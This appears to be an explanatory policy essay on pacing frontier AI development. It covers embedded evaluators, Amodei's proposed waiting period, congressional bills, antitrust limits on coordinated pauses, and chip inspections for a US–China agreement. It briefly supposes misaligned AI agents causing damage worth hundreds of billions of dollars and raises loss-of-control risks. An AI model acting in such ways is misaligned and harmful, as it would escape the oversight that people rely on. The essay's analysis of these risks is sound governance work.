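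Evaluators could help with the fourth step of the argument, that no lab can rely on its rivals to hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can pace themselves only if each quickly notices when the other speeds up. METR's staff might notice a lab speeding up, but they may not be able to tell anyone. OpenAI could trust Anthropic to go slowly only if it had the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment.

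METR could report whether a lab was keeping to an agreed limit without revealing how the lab does its research. It already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but the two companies would first have to agree on a limit.

Mowshowitz complains that the labs have not given the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to hide. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* suspects that METR is too close to Anthropic to judge it fairly, but METR has publicly criticized two of Anthropic's risk reports, which counts against that suspicion. A harder problem is that even honest evaluators may not understand what they see. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that it is getting harder to work out why models do what they do.

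### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei published principles for a law that would bind every American frontier lab. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits the same day. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wanted "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

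Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes Amodei's plan. Labs would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, not only when they released it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, regulators could block dangerous ones, and every frontier lab would have to accept embedded evaluators.

The other two principles are about speed. A lab that built a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next ones, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also stop labs from training or using models above certain levels of ability until safety had improved to match. Amodei doesn't specify those levels.

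The waiting period would hardly slow the labs at their present pace. Hammond estimates that big improvements have recently come every three to six months, or two to four times a year. He fears that once AI fully automates AI research, an improvement of the same size could come every day. A 60-day wait would limit labs to about six such improvements a year, and a 90-day wait to about four. Daniel Eth, who writes about AI safety, compared pausing to braking a car and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to it.

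If the threshold for "much more capable" is too high, a lab could build a long series of slightly better models and never have to wait.

Anthropic has already begun some of this alone. It has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. It also plans to wait 14 days after training a new model before using the results to make future models more capable. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

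The six-week delay is further evidence against the strong version of the claim about competition, that no lab can hold back without falling behind, though we don't yet know how much it will set Anthropic back. The 14-day wait supports the middle version. Anthropic will wait two weeks by itself but wants the law to make everyone wait two or three months, and the difference is a rough measure of the extra caution it thinks it can't exercise alone. A company that wanted to look careful without giving up much might choose the same numbers.

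#### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan obvious regulatory capture. He argued that big labs could absorb the fixed costs, but the many small companies that customise models for businesses could not. Amodei's rules would apply only to frontier companies, however, so most of the firms Sacks mentioned would be exempt. A start-up that wanted to catch up with Anthropic would still have to pay those costs eventually.

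In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the proposal comes from the company that is winning the race. A general freeze would suit the leader, but the waiting period would require a lab with a much stronger model to hold it back while its rivals kept working.

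Anthropic's lobbying gives critics a better argument. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found the draft much weaker than a bill already in Congress, and thought it might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Amodei's November principles are stricter, since they would let states pass tougher laws and would leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. The charge of capture will look weak if Anthropic supports a bill that contains all this, but lobbying to remove the costly parts would show that the critics were right.

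Mowshowitz worries, more practically, that labs will treat compulsory risk reports as paperwork. Anthropic has already written a safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 while keeping its own separate policy.

### Could the labs simply agree?

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed a way for labs to stop together without choosing a date in advance. Every lab would test its models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the relevant work and tell the others, who would pause similar work until they had adequate precautions. Under this scheme, OpenAI's rivals would also have stopped some of their training after the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI would have lost less ground by being careful.

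American antitrust law complicates any agreement between rivals to slow down. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat one as a conspiracy among competitors to restrict output or innovation, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. If Grace's four executives agreed by telephone to slow down, the call could be used as evidence against them.

Lawyers disagree about how serious an obstacle antitrust law is. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks labs have more room for joint safety work than people assume. This is more plausible for sharing test results than for delaying products. Hammond proposes using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives them some protection from antitrust suits. The labs could then share safety practices,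 pay for independent testing and enforce coordinated delays.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. They have reason to be suspicious, since companies that meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices or how to keep out newcomers. A law that required every lab to slow down would avoid the problem, because the companies wouldn't need to agree on anything.

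### The bills before Congress

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues describe the main differences between the bills.

| Bill | Who would test models | Power over releases | Power over speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a model | The government could limit how fast abilities grow |
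| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | An advanced model would need approval | No direct limit |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | No direct limit |

The SAFE AI Act would weaken two steps of the argument that competition undermines safety. With its limits on growth, American labs would no longer have to trust one another to hold back. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, so outsiders would bear less of it. Liability works for an accident like the one at Hugging Face, but it works badly for a catastrophe because no company could pay for the damage.

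Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, misaligned agents might be able to do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is right, agents could become that dangerous before the bill's ordinary rules take effect.

Trump could also veto the SAFE AI Act. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need votes from 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans, but the bill has only one Republican backer.

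Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), their summary defined superintelligence partly as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". AI already does better than people at some kinds of mathematics, so a court would have to decide how much of human ability a model must match before the ban applies.

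#### Who would hold the power?

A government that can stop any company from training a powerful model might use that power to help its friends or keep the best models for itself. Accelerationists fear this, and so do some safety advocates. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed letting officials block models only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes those dangers worse. He also wanted safeguards against political favouritism.

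Hammond answers that doing nothing could concentrate power even more, because the first company to automate AI research might pull far ahead of everyone, including the government. Both dangers are real. Narrow powers and independent courts would reduce the danger from government, but wouldn't stop an administration from secretly building its own superintelligence.

### An agreement with China

American laws would not directly slow Chinese labs. Amodei proposes coordinating with China on safety while tightening controls on chips. The controls protect the American lead, but they also help explain why Chinese commentators see his plan as hostile. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that cooperation among democracies isn't enough, and proposes that the United Nations develop inspections based on experience with arms control.

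Inspectors could keep track of advanced chips and large data centres fairly well. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count many of them as they leave the factory. Large data centres are hard to hide because 100,000 modern AI chips use more than 100 megawatts of electricity, about as much as a small city. It is much harder to find out what the chips are doing, because the same machines can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. A researcher can also think of a better training method without using many chips.

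Counting chips has already proved difficult. Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, is accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress he hadn't known of any diversion. If the seller can lose track of chips, an inspector who sees only the sales records could lose track of them too. One of the bills Amodei supports would require closer tracking of chips sold abroad.

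In blog and forum discussions, opponents of a joint pause usually raise cheating first. One commenter argued that China would spend the pause building chip factories, and that by the time the United States caught it breaking the agreement, the American lead would have shrunk from ten years to two or none. Any pause would therefore have to cover chip production too. A supporter replied that China's weakness in chips is a reason to negotiate now, because China will have less to gain from a pause once it has caught up.

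Another commenter imagined the Chinese government using the app WeChat to train AI secretly on more than a billion phones. Others replied that phone chips are badly suited to training and that the connections between phones are far too slow. They are right for now, but a treaty that defines a data centre too narrowly still encourages people to build systems that fall outside the definition.

Several people trusted the United States no more than China. They expected an American military or intelligence agency to keep developing AI in secret, and thought both governments might negotiate weak inspections so that each could cheat. One optimist replied that AI would still slow down, because secret projects can't earn billions from customers or learn from public use. A sceptic answered that safety researchers outside the secret projects would be studying old models while the dangerous ones got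 further ahead.

The danger from a hidden project depends largely on its size. If Scott Alexander's tenfold estimate of the American advantage in computing power is right, and each country secretly kept a tenth of its chips working, the Chinese project would have 1% of present American computing power and the American project would have 10%. China therefore has more to fear from American cheating than the United States has from Chinese cheating, at least until China catches up on chips. Inspections would have to reassure both sides, but they wouldn't have to be perfect, as long as they found any large project before it could overtake everyone who had stopped.

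### When a pause ends

Some technologists fear that if labs kept buying chips during a pause, they could train a far larger model as soon as it ended, and society would face several years' worth of improvement at once. If a lab's computing power tripled every year, it would have nine times as much after a two-year pause, but only about 30% more after a 90-day one.

This is a good argument against a long pause that covers training but not chips, and against ending any pause all at once. Governments could instead raise the permitted amount of computing power in steps. They could also limit chip production, as the commenters who worried about China suggested, though that would make the pause much harder on people who use AI for ordinary work.

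Grace's 2022 essay lists a related objection, that safety work done far ahead of time is nearly useless, so it might be better to get close to dangerous AI first and then stop. That was a stronger reason to keep going in 2022 than it is now, because researchers can already learn from current models. Amodei describes these models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, and OpenAI has tens of thousands of its agents' messages from July alone to study.
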